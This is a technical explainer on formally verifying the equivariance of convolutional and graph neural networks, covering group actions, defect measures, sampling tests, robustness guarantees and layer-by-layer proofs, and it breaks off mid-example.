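# Formally checking the equivariance of convolutional and graph neural networks

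## Equivariance and how convolutional and graph networks are built

A neural network F is equivariant to an input transformation T if transforming an input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. In symbols, F(Tx) = T′F(x) for every input x, where T′ is the matching transformation of the output.

Convolutional and graph neural networks are both designed around equivariance. Convolutional networks, long the standard choice for images, apply the same rule to every part of a picture, so moving the picture should move the output with it. Graph neural networks work on nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the junctions and roads of a city, and their results should not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Formal checking means trying to determine whether a particular network, with its trained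 weights and its handling of borders, is equivariant. A checker may prove the equivariance equation for all inputs in a stated set, bound the largest violation, or produce an input that violates it.

### Groups, actions and two running cases

Two shifts of a picture in a row make another shift, and every shift has an opposite that undoes it. The shifts form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (gh)k = g(hk). There must be an identity element e with eg = ge = g, and every element g must have an inverse g⁻¹ with gg⁻¹ = g⁻¹g = e. Whole-pixel shifts of the plane are pairs of integers under addition, with the zero shift as identity. The reorderings of n nodes also form a group, with n! elements, since there are n choices for the first place, n − 1 for the next, and so on.

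A group defines only how its elements combine, so a group action is needed to define how they transform data. Geometric Deep Learning's *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on networks with built-in symmetry, sets two conditions for an action: the identity element e leaves all data unchanged, and acting with h and then g has the same effect as acting with the combined element gh. Every transformation in an action is therefore reversible, because acting with g and then g⁻¹ has the same effect as acting with e.

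An image x assigns a value x(u) to each pixel position u, and a shift by t acts on it to give the image (Tx)(u) = x(u − t). The sign is negative because the value at u after the shift was at u − t before it. For example, after a shift of two columns to the right, column 5 holds the value that was in column 3.

A graph can be represented by a feature matrix X, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins u and v, and a 0 otherwise. A permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, relabels the nodes. It turns X into PX and A into PAPᵀ, since the rows and columns of A must be reordered in the same way as the rows of X. Geometric Deep Learning's *Graphs* defines a function F as permutation equivariant if F(PX, PAPᵀ) = PF(X, A) for every P.

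Invariance is the case where T′ changes nothing, so that F(Tx) = F(x). Which property a designer wants depends on the task. A network that outlines a tumour in a scan should move its outline when the scan moves, whereas a network that only reports whether there is a tumour should give the same answer. Relabelling the atoms of a molecule should relabel the predictions for each atom in the same way, but leave a prediction of the whole molecule's toxicity unchanged.

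The group structure also reduces the number of transformations that need a separate proof. If F is equivariant to T and to S on all inputs, then F(STx) = S′F(Tx) = S′T′F(x), so F is also equivariant to the combination ST. On an infinite grid, proving equivariance to one-pixel shifts right and down is enough to prove it for every whole-pixel shift, including shifts left and up.

### The convolutional layer

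A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products:

(Kx)(u) = Σₐ k(a) · x(u + a)

Here a runs over the offsets that the kernel covers. Signal-processing texts usually flip the kernel and reserve the word convolution for the flipped version, but the difference doesn't matter here because training chooses the weights. Geometric Deep Learning's *Grids* works through a 3×3 kernel with ones at the corners and the centre and zeros elsewhere. Each output value is the sum of five pixels, and a 7×7 image yields a 5×5 output because the kernel fits in only five places along each side. Colour images and intermediate layers have several channels, so the kernel has a separate weight for each combination of offset, input channel and output channel, but the weights still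 don't depend on the position u.

Padding adds extra values around the border of the input to keep the output from shrinking. Suppose a kernel adds up three neighbouring values in a row of four pixels, (3, 1, 4, 2). Without padding, the output is (8, 7). Zero padding places a 0 beyond each end and gives (4, 8, 7, 6). Circular padding treats the row as a ring, so that the 2 stands to the left of the 3, and gives (6, 8, 7, 9). The two padded outputs differ only at the ends, because the kernel covers only real pixels when it computes the 8 and the 7.

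The stride is the step by which the kernel moves. With stride 2, the layer computes only every second output, so the zero-padded example shrinks to (4, 7). For a row of n pixels, a kernel of size k, p padded values at each end and stride s, the output has ⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 entries. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give these relations for convolutional, pooling and transposed convolutional layers. Stride is also the simplest reason T′ can differ from T. After a layer of stride 2, shifting the input by two pixels corresponds to shifting the output by one position.

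Pooling reduces a small window to one number, usually its maximum or mean, and often has its own stride. A basic convolutional block has a convolution, a nonlinear function applied to each value, and a pooling step. Many classifiers end with global pooling, which averages over all positions and so turns a map that moves with the picture into a summary that should stay the same when the picture moves.

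One output value depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. Three layers with kernels of size 3 and stride 1 have a receptive field of 7 pixels, which is a radius of 3. If the first layer has stride 2, the field grows to 11 pixels and the radius to 5. Padding is not in the formula, but it affects which positions the field covers. In one of their examples, a layer with kernel size 3, stride 3 and one padded value precedes a layer with kernel size 2, and the first output depends on positions −1 to 4, of which −1 is outside the image.

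### The graph layer

Pixels in the interior of an image all have the same number of neighbours, and each neighbour has a direction. Nodes of a graph have neither advantage: one may have two neighbours and another two hundred, and no neighbour is the left one. A graph layer therefore combines the neighbours' features by an operation whose result does not depend on their order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. This step is aggregation. An update function, the same for every node, then computes the node's new features from its old ones and the aggregate:

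h(u) = φ( x(u), Σᵥ ψ(x(v)) )

The sum runs over the neighbours v of u, and ψ and φ are small trainable networks.

Suppose a chain of three nodes, 1–2–3, has features 5, 1 and 2. The update subtracts the sum of the neighbours' features from each node's own feature and replaces negative results with zero. Node 1 gets 5 − 1 = 4, node 2 gets 1 − 7 = −6, which becomes 0, and node 3 gets 2 − 1 = 1. If we swap the labels of nodes 1 and 2, the features become 1, 5, 2 and the edges join 1 to 2 and 1 to 3. The same rule then gives 0, 4, 1, which are the old outputs in the new order.

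*Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) sorts most graph layers into three kinds by how they compute a neighbour's contribution to a node's output. Convolutional layers multiply the neighbour's features by a fixed coefficient, often one that depends on the graph's edges. Attentional layers compute the coefficient from the features of both nodes. Message-passing layers, the most general kind, compute a vector, the "message", from both nodes' features, then add up the messages. Many writers use "message passing" for all three kinds. Information travels one edge per layer, so after L layers a node's receptive field, the set of nodes its output can depend on, includes nodes up to L edges away.

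### ReLU and piecewise-linear networks

Convolution with fixed weights is an affine function, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A chain of affine functions is also affine, so adding layers would achieve little without nonlinear steps between them. The usual nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

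ReLU is itself affine on either side of zero, and a network of affine layers and ReLU units inherits this structure. Its input space divides into cells with flat boundaries, and on each cell the whole network is one affine function. Take two inputs and two units:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cut the plane into four cells.

| Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 | F on this cell |
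|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ − 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring formulas give the same value on the line between their regions, so F is continuous but has kinks. At (2, 1), for example, both units are active and F = 1 + 2 = 3, which matches 2·2 − 1.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, list the components that keep a network in this class. Fully connected and convolutional layers, mean pooling and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) all qualify. Batch normalisation qualifies after training, when its scaling constants are fixed. Max pooling also qualifies, but it adds boundaries where two candidates for the maximum tie. Graph layers with sum, mean or max aggregation qualify if the graph is fixed and the functions φ and ψ are piecewise linear.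 Attention generally does not qualify, because it multiplies one function of the input by another.

On a single cell the network is linear, so a checker can use linear programming to find its exact maximum and minimum there. Checking the whole network is harder because there can be many cells. Ten units in the first layer cut a plane into at most 56 cells, but they can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when the input has ten or more dimensions, and an image has thousands. Duan and colleagues therefore avoid listing the cells in advance, and split a region only when answering a particular question requires it.

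### Convolution on an endless grid

On a grid without borders, convolution is equivariant to shifts, and the proof takes three lines. Let K be the convolution with kernel k, and T the shift by t. Then at every position u:

(K(Tx))(u) = Σₐ k(a) · (Tx)(u + a)

= Σₐ k(a) · x(u + a − t)

= (Kx)(u − t) = (T(Kx))(u)

The first line applies the definition of convolution to the shifted image, and the second substitutes the definition of the shift. The resulting sum is the convolution of the original image at position u − t, which is the last line. The argument requires the weight k(a) to be the same at every u and the grid to have a pixel at u + a − t for all u, a and t. A ReLU after the convolution preserves equivariance because, as *Geometric Deep Learning* points out, any function that acts on each position separately does so. *Grids* shows that the converse also holds on a ring of pixels, where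 a linear map commutes with the shift only if it is a convolution.

Equivariance still needs checking because this short proof covers an ideal layer in exact arithmetic, and a deployed network has neither. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) finds that in networks designed to be equivariant to rotations, a single subsampling layer can break the guarantee for the whole network, depending on the width and height of the input. Low-precision arithmetic can also introduce errors. In the tests of two materials-science models in *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models through Low-Precision Emulation* (2026), ordinary 32-bit arithmetic met the criterion for rotation equivariance, the shorter TF32 format narrowly missed it, and the error with BF16 was two orders of magnitude larger. *Quantized SO(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Efficient Molecular Property Prediction* (2026)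 reports small violations after compression to 8 bits in a model that is exactly equivariant in full precision. Programmers also make mistakes that a casual test will miss. *GC-LIF* (2026) describes a sign error that reverses the direction of a rotation. Testing only half-turns would not reveal it, because a half-turn is the same in both directions.

Even with correct code and exact arithmetic, the equation F(Tx) = T′F(x) has no definite meaning for a finite image until we specify what enters at the edge when the image shifts. Suppose we shift the row (3, 1, 4, 2) one pixel to the right. The 2 drops off, and the leftmost pixel needs a value. If that value is 0, the new row is (0, 3, 1, 4), and shifting back gives (3, 1, 4, 0), so these shifts are not reversible and do not form a group action. Wrapping the row around gives (2, 3, 1, 4), which is reversible, but a real camera does not move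 the right-hand edge of a scene to the left of the picture. When the camera turns, something new comes into view, so the original image does not determine the shifted one. Geometric Deep Learning's *Group Convolution on Homogeneous Spaces* treats a finite medical scan as an infinite grid filled up with zeros. Shifts of that grid do form a group action, but the array in the computer's memory still stops at the border.

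## What it means to pass an equivariance check

Once a checker has chosen T and T′, including what enters at the border, the equivariance defect measures how far the network is from equivariance at an input x:

H(x) = F(Tx) − T′F(x)

H(x) has one coordinate for each output of F, and it is zero exactly where equivariance holds. People who call a network equivariant may be making any of four claims.

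| Claim | Content | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | H(x) = 0 for every x in a domain D | One x in D with H(x) ≠ 0 |
| Approximate | No coordinate of H(x) exceeds a tolerance ε in size, for any x in D | One x in D with a larger coordinate |
| Average | H(x) is small on average over some data | A large average on a big enough sample |
| Class-level | The highest-scoring class is the same for x and Tx | One x whose class changes |

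An exact claim implies the other three on the same inputs, and an approximate claim implies an average of at most ε. A low average implies much less. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that should give the same answer when the inputs trade places:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 100 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.99)

Here T swaps the inputs and T′ changes nothing. The defect is zero unless an input exceeds 0.99, which happens for about 2% of points drawn uniformly from the square. The average defect is about 0.01, but F(1, 0) = 2 and F(0, 1) = 1, so the worst defect is 1, a hundred times the average. A tester who tries 100 random points has a 13% chance of finding no violation. If we raise the threshold to 0.9999 and the weight to 10,000, the worst defect is still 1, but the average falls to 0.0001 and the chance of finding no violation rises to 98%.

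### Norm, domain and transformations

Measuring the size of a defect with many coordinates requires a norm, a rule that assigns the defect a single number. Suppose the output is a map of 10,000 values. In one network a single value is off by 1, and in another every value is off by 0.01.

| Defect | Largest coordinate | Euclidean length | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value off by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
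| All values off by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Only the largest coordinate distinguishes the two cases. Duan and colleagues use it in their definition of approximate equivariance, and ε refers to it here unless stated otherwise. How strict a tolerance is depends on the units of the output. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict for scores in the hundreds but too loose to be useful for outputs around 0.001.

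The domain matters just as much. The box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 consists mostly of noise that no camera would record, so requiring a proof over the whole box may be stricter than the user needs. An average over photographs, however, may not hold for other pictures. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on their training images, and that the gap was larger on tissue slides and retina scans, which are unlike the training data.

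The result also depends on which transformations the checker tries. A ReLU commutes exactly with whole-pixel shifts, but not with half-pixel shifts, which interpolate between neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring values are −1 and 3. Averaging them first gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives 0 and 3, whose average is 1.5. Gruver and colleagues point out that tests with whole-pixel shifts miss this kind of error. They trace it to aliasing, the distortion that arises when a grid is too coarse to represent the detail in a signal.

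Finally, the tester has to choose the right T′. When an image is rotated by 180°, the output of a Sobel filter, a small kernel that detects edges in one direction, rotates too and changes sign. The defect is therefore large if T′ only rotates the output, but zero if T′ also flips the sign. An equivariance claim is meaningful only if T′ is fixed in advance, because every one-to-one function F satisfies the equivariance equation with T′ = FTF⁻¹. A tester who could choose any T′ after seeing the network could therefore pass almost any network.

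### When the predicted class cannot change

Suppose a classifier should be invariant, and no score changes by more than ε when T acts on the input. Let y be the highest-scoring class at x and j any other class. In the worst case the score of y falls by ε and the score of j rises by ε, so

F_y(Tx) − F_j(Tx) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − 2ε

If class y's score exceeds every other class's score by more than 2ε, y still has the highest score after the transformation. The factor of 2 is necessary because, with ε = 0.1, scores of 3.0 and 2.8 can both become 2.9. For a network that classifies every pixel, the same rule applies at each position once T′ has aligned the two outputs.

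The rule is sufficient but not necessary, and a network may keep its predicted class with a much smaller lead. For example, adding 5 to every score produces a defect of 5 but changes no prediction. A checker who cares only about the class can get a tighter condition by bounding the change in F_y − F_j directly.

Conversely, a stable class does not imply a small defect, because scores of 10 and 0 can become 1 and 0 without changing the winner. Duan and colleagues took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, shifted each by one pixel in all eight directions, and compared the predicted classes. They report a pass rate of 85% and 58 failures. Since 58 failures in 800 comparisons would be a pass rate of 93%, the 85% probably counts images that kept their class under all eight shifts. Either way, the experiment tested only the predicted classes of 100 images,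 so it puts no bound on H.

### From a few transformations to a whole group

One-pixel shifts generate the group of whole-pixel shifts on an infinite grid, meaning that every such shift is a combination of them. For any group, exact equivariance to the generators implies exact equivariance to the whole group. On a restricted domain D, this argument works only if D is also closed under the generators, so that Tx is in D whenever x is. The step F(STx) = S′F(Tx) uses equivariance to S at the input Tx, which a proof on D would not cover if Tx lay outside D.

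If D is also closed under T⁻¹, equivariance under T implies equivariance under T⁻¹. Substituting T⁻¹x for x in F(Tx) = T′F(x) gives F(x) = T′F(T⁻¹x), and therefore F(T⁻¹x) = T′⁻¹F(x). In a finite group this step is unnecessary, because repeating T enough times produces T⁻¹. The output transformations must also combine in the same way as the input transformations.

The box of all images with values between 0 and 1 is closed under circular shifts and quarter-turns, but a small box around one photograph usually is not, because shifting the photograph moves it outside the box.

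Approximate equivariance also extends from generators to the group, but the errors add up. Suppose S and T each have a defect of at most ε on D, and S′ is linear. Adding and subtracting S′F(Tx) splits the defect of the combination in two:

F(STx) − S′T′F(x) = [F(S(Tx)) − S′F(Tx)] + S′[F(Tx) − T′F(x)]

The first bracket is the defect of S at Tx, which is at most ε. The second is the defect of T at x, with S′ applied to it. If S′ preserves the norm, this term is also at most ε, and the total is at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, a combination of k generators has a defect of at most kε.

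The condition on the norm matters because permuting outputs preserves both the largest coordinate and the Euclidean length, while rotating a vector preserves only its length. For example, a 45° turn takes (1, 1) to (0, √2), which increases the largest coordinate by 41%. It is therefore better to add up errors in the Euclidean norm for networks that predict forces or velocities.

Permutations show how large the accumulated error can become. A list of 34 items has 34! ≈ 2.95 × 10³⁸ orderings, and the 33 swaps of adjacent items generate all of them. If a network is exactly equivariant to those 33 swaps on a closed domain, it is exactly equivariant to every permutation. But reversing the list takes 34 · 33 / 2 = 561 adjacent swaps, so a tolerance of ε per swap guarantees only an overall tolerance of 561ε. To guarantee a total error below 0.01, the error per swap would have to stay below about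 0.000018.

Errors can accumulate in this way. Let F(x) = ε(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + 34·x₃₄), with every input between 0 and 1, and suppose F should be invariant. An adjacent swap changes F by at most ε. If the first 17 inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, reversing the list raises F from 153ε to 442ε, a defect of 289ε.

Checking more swaps can give a tighter bound. The list has 561 possible swaps of two items, adjacent or not, and any permutation needs at most 33 of them. If the equivariance error for each swap is at most ε, the error for any permutation is at most 33ε.

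### What samples can support

Most published equivariance figures come from samples. For their graph experiment, Duan and colleagues randomly relabelled a 34-node graph 50 times and found a largest error of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is what rounding in 64-bit arithmetic would produce. If all 50 randomly drawn permutations pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of all permutations fail. But a 34-node graph has 34! permutations, and 5.8% of them is 1.7 × 10³⁷. The sample is good evidence that failures are not common, but ruling out rare failures requires an argument about the network's structure or the generators of the permutation group.

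#### Mean error

The most direct way to summarize the defect is to average its square over sampled inputs and transformations. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, relate a version of this average to the training loss. They rotate a molecule, run the network, and rotate the output back. An equivariant network gives the same result for every rotation, so the variance of the results across rotations measures the violation. When every orientation is equally likely in the data, this variance is half the mean squared defect.

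For squared-error loss, the total loss is the squared error of the averaged prediction plus this variance. If the right answer is 10 and the predictions for two orientations are 11 and 13, the loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The averaged prediction is 12, so its squared error is 4 and the variance is 1, which means 20% of the loss comes from imperfect equivariance. With few rotations, the plain estimate of the variance is too low, by a fifth on average for five rotations, and Shen and colleagues correct for this bias.

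They applied the measure to molecular models that have no built-in rotation symmetry and learn it from randomly rotated examples. In a model of atomic forces, the share of the loss due to imperfect equivariance fell to about 0.1% within 10,000 training steps. It later rose to 0.3% because the rest of the loss kept falling while the equivariance error levelled off, so a rising share does not necessarily mean a growing error. In a protein generator, the share reached about 6% at one stage of generation and was 0.04% at another. Five to ten rotations per molecule gave stable estimates of the mean because the networks responded smoothly to rotation, but such a sample does not identify the worst rotation or molecule.

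*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) defines a root-mean-square error over all the transformed copies of a single input. This error is zero exactly when equivariance holds at almost all of those copies, or at all of them if the network is continuous. In either case, the result applies only to that input and its copies.

#### The Lie derivative

For continuous transformations such as rotation, Gruver and colleagues measure how fast equivariance begins to fail. Let Tₜ be rotation by the angle t. Their Lie derivative is the rate of change, at t = 0, of

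T′₋ₜ F(Tₜx)

which is the output for the rotated input, rotated back. Averaging its squared length over data, and dividing by the number of outputs, gives the local equivariance error.

If the Lie derivative is zero at every input, for every direction in which the group can move, then F is equivariant to every transformation reachable by moving in those directions. This is the generator argument with infinitely small generators. Errors accumulate here too. If the derivative has length at most δ everywhere along the path from x to Tₜx, and T′ preserves length, the defect after a rotation by t radians is at most δt, or about 3.14δ for a half-turn. In practice, researchers average the derivative over a set of images and do not bound it along whole paths, and Gruver and colleagues call it only a proxy for global equivariance.

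One advantage of the derivative is that it splits into a contribution from each layer. Other measures need normalising before they can compare layers of different sizes, and the choice of normalisation can change which layers seem to cause the error. Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate models tended to have smaller equivariance errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers, which don't have shift equivariance built in.

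Later work extends the method to other transformations, such as changes in a signal's sampling frequency (*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, 2025). But the result is only as accurate as the assumed T′, as Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* with four models of rotated point clouds. Low values should mean high equivariance in both columns.

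| Model | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained with rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The local equivariance error ranks the exactly equivariant model last because its internal features rotate in a way that does not match the assumed T′. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's output barely changes with the input.

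The alternative in the last column, centred kernel alignment (CKA), needs no assumed T′. It compares the pattern of similarities among a batch of examples before and after the transformation. Any linear T′ that preserves lengths and angles leaves this pattern unchanged, so a value below 1 rules out equivariance with every such T′, but not with other kinds. For example, when Schlesinger and colleagues scrambled the output labels of an equivariant filter without losing any information, CKA fell to 0.04. A value of 1 does not prove equivariance with a particular T′ either. CKA also barely detects aliasing. For rotations that require interpolation, measuring the equivariance defect directly gave errors two to three orders of magnitude larger than CKA indicated.

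#### Statistical tests

A statistical test replaces the score with a decision that has a known error rate. In the basic version, a tester measures a sample's asymmetry, then measures it again after each of B random transformations of the sample. The p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B), where m is the number of repeat measurements at least as large as the original. If the symmetry is real, rejecting it whenever p ≤ 0.05 produces a false rejection at most 5% of the time. The proof of this guarantee requires the transformations to form a group, as *Multiple testing* (2026) emphasises, so it does not cover shifts that drop pixels at the border.

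Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, extended such tests from the symmetry of data to the equivariance of a relation between inputs and outputs. They trained two copies of a small classifier of handwritten digits, one with rotated images in its training data and one without. After the 30th pass through the training data, they ran the test on 1,000 samples of 100 images each. For the copy trained with rotated images, the test rejected invariance in about 5% of samples, the rate expected of a perfectly invariant network.

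That result is compatible with exact invariance, but also with a violation too small or too rare for 100 images to reveal. In simulations where the asymmetry was confined to two dimensions, Chiu and colleagues found that the tests missed it more often as the number of symmetric dimensions grew. They also warn against testing repeatedly during training and interpreting each result on its own. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A tester who can run the network at will can refute exact equivariance more easily, with a single input whose defect is clearly above rounding error.

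### Carrying a robustness guarantee to transformed copies

A robustness guarantee limits the effect of small disturbances: for every x̃ within distance r of x, the output F(x̃) is within δ of F(x). Proving this for one input can take a lot of computation. Equivariance extends the result to every transformed copy at no further cost. If T and T′ preserve distances, every input within r of Tx has the form Tx̃ with x̃ within r of x, so

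‖F(Tx̃) − F(Tx)‖ = ‖T′F(x̃) − T′F(x)‖ = ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ

In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) build equivariance into the definition of robustness. They let an attacker disturb x by up to r and then apply any transformation in the group. The network passes if its output, transformed back, always stays within δ of F(x). With r = 0, δ bounds the equivariance error at x. They prove that an exactly equivariant network meets this definition whenever it meets the ordinary definition of robustness.

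The gain is large for graphs because relabelling the nodes can alter most of the adjacency matrix without altering the graph. A proof that a graph network tolerates r added or removed edges therefore also covers every graph that comes within r edges of the original after some relabelling. Deciding whether two graphs are that close is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, but the guarantee doesn't depend on deciding this.

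Many equivariant networks have no existing robustness proof to extend. For these, Schuchardt and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which combines a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. The noise and the rule for combining outputs must also respect the symmetry, or the smoothed network loses it. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions works for rotations. For models predicting the forces in eight kinds of molecule, the average guaranteed limits on the change in predictions were 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' average test errors, for disturbances of up to 2 femtometres. These guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty, because the method estimates the smoothed outputs by sampling.

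Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, study how steeply the class lead changes when the input is disturbed. A lead of m that changes by at most L per unit of disturbance cannot vanish within a distance of m/L. They argue that this slope is equally steep at all transformed copies of an input if the transformations preserve the norm, which is correct for an invariant classifier. A safe distance calculated from the slope would then apply to every copy. However, they use CLEVER, which estimates the steepest slope near an input from sampled gradients. The sample can miss the steepest point, so the resulting distances are estimated, not proven.

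All of this assumes exact equivariance, and Schuchardt and colleagues leave "almost equivariant" networks to future work. A uniform bound on the defect is enough to give a guarantee for these networks. If the defect, measured in the same norm as δ, is at most ε at x and at every x̃ within r of x, then replacing F(Tx̃) by T′F(x̃) and F(Tx) by T′F(x) introduces an error of at most ε each time, so the guarantee at the transformed copy becomes δ + 2ε. A low average defect is not enough, because an attacker can choose the x̃ where the defect is largest.

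*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) derives a uniform bound of this kind for networks with adjustable symmetry. The bound holds for every transformation in a compact, connected continuous group, such as the rotations of space. It grows with the length of the input and the size of the weights, so it gives a fixed ε only if the length of the inputs is limited.

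## Proving equivariance from the layers

We can often prove that a network is exactly equivariant from its layers, without searching over inputs. The proof shows that each layer is equivariant, and then that a chain of equivariant layers is too.

### The layer equation

Let R(g) and R′(g) be the matrices by which a group element g acts on the input and output of a layer. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, is equivariant to g if WR(g)x = R′(g)Wx for every x. Two matrices that agree on every vector are equal, so the condition is

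W R(g) = R′(g) W

The input no longer appears, so only a finite list of equalities between numbers remains. As with any exact equivariance claim, it is enough to check them for the group's generators.

Let W be the matrix of a circular convolution on a ring of three pixels, with weight 2 for the pixel itself, 1 for its right-hand neighbour and 4 for its left-hand neighbour. The shift S moves every value one place to the right and the last value to the front, and it generates all the shifts of the ring. WS is W with its columns moved one place to the left, and SW is W with its rows moved down by one. The table compares W with a zero-padded version V, in which the two weights that wrap around the ring are 0.

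| Row | W | WS | SW | V | VS | SV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 1 4 | 1 4 2 | 1 4 2 | 2 1 0 | 1 0 2 | 0 4 2 |
| 2 | 4 2 1 | 2 1 4 | 2 1 4 | 4 2 1 | 2 1 4 | 2 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 4 2 | 4 2 1 | 4 2 1 | 0 4 2 | 4 2 0 | 4 2 1 |

WS and SW are equal, so W is equivariant to every shift of the ring. V is not, because VS and SV differ in four entries. The defect at an input x is H(x) = (VS − SV)x. For example, the defect at (0, 0, 1) is the third column of VS − SV, which is (0, 4, −1).

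When the transformations only permute coordinates, the equation specifies which weights must be equal. On the ring of three pixels, it reduces nine free weights to three. For a continuous group, one equation for each independent direction of movement and one for each discrete generator, such as a reflection, are enough. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites an algorithm by Finzi, Welling and Wilson that constructs equivariant layers, with the computation required growing polynomially in the number of these equations.

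Geometric Deep Learning gives a general recipe, group convolution, which compares the input with a copy of a filter transformed by each element of the group. Comparing an input transformed by h with the filter transformed by g gives the same number as comparing the original input with the filter transformed by h⁻¹g. Transforming the input therefore only rearranges the outputs. The recipe is practical only for small groups because it stores a value for every element, which means 3.6 million values for the permutations of ten nodes.

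### Biases, activations and other components

A bias b preserves equivariance if R′(g)b = b, so for shifts b must be the same at every position. A layer that learns a separate bias for each pixel fails this condition even if its weights form a convolution.

Pointwise functions such as ReLU commute with any permutation of the coordinates. Chen and colleagues prove that a hidden action commutes with ReLU only if it permutes the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. Rotations generally do not commute with ReLU. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45° and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71). Networks whose hidden features are directions in space therefore need other nonlinear steps, such as rescaling a vector by a function of its length.

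Pooling over a window around every position is equivariant to shifts for the same reason convolution is. With a stride, it is equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of the stride. Global pooling turns equivariance to circular shifts into invariance.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so it is equivariant to any transformation that only moves positions. During training, these numbers depend on the other images in the batch, so the output is not a function of one image alone. Layer normalisation computes a mean and variance from the input itself. If they are computed over all positions, a circular shift or a relabelling of nodes doesn't change them, so the layer is equivariant if its learned scales and offsets are the same at every position.

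A residual sum is equivariant if both branches transform in the same way. Separate equivariance of each branch is not enough. Under a half-turn, for example, the output of a Sobel filter changes sign but the image does not, so their sum generally transforms in neither way.

### Induction over the layers

Let fᵢ be the i-th layer, Fᵢ the first i layers together, and Rᵢ(g) the action of g on the output of layer i. If Fᵢ₋₁ is equivariant, then

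Fᵢ(R₀(g)x) = fᵢ(Fᵢ₋₁(R₀(g)x)) = fᵢ(Rᵢ₋₁(g)Fᵢ₋₁(x)) = Rᵢ(g)Fᵢ(x)

so Fᵢ is equivariant too. Starting from the first layer, the argument reaches the last. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) uses the same induction. Each layer must accept the action that the previous layer produces, which is why an ordinary fully connected layer at the end of a convolutional network usually breaks the chain.

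The number of checks grows with the number of layers and generators, but does not depend on how many linear pieces the network has. Circular convolution satisfies the layer equation for any kernel weights, so one proof covers every network of the same design, at any stage of training.

A fully connected layer can satisfy the equation too, but only with particular weights, which training on transformed examples usually only approximates. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (Hoyos, Ubaru and colleagues, 2026) applied several one-step models repeatedly to their own output. A network that had learned its symmetry from transformed examples had an error of about 1% per step and had lost the symmetry by step 400. The error of a trained layer with built-in equivariance stayed at the level of rounding, fourteen orders of magnitude lower. The paper also tested Orb-v3, a widely used model of atomic forces that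 learns rotation symmetry from data, by using it to move the atoms of crystals until they settled. In 47% of 150 sampled crystals, the symmetry of the settled crystal depended on its starting orientation, a dependence with no physical meaning.

Averaging offers an exact guarantee for a finite group without any conditions on the layers. Run the network on every transformed copy of the input, transform each output back, and take the mean:

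F̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ R′(g)⁻¹ F(R(g)x)

The sum is over the |G| elements of the group. Replacing x by R(h)x reorders the terms and multiplies the result by R′(h), so F̄ is equivariant for any F. Each prediction requires running the network |G| times.

### When the layers fail but the network passes

The layerwise proof is sufficient but not necessary. Consider a network with two inputs that multiplies the second by 2, applies ReLU to both, and then halves the second:

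F(x₁, x₂) = (ReLU(x₁), ½ReLU(2x₂)) = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂))

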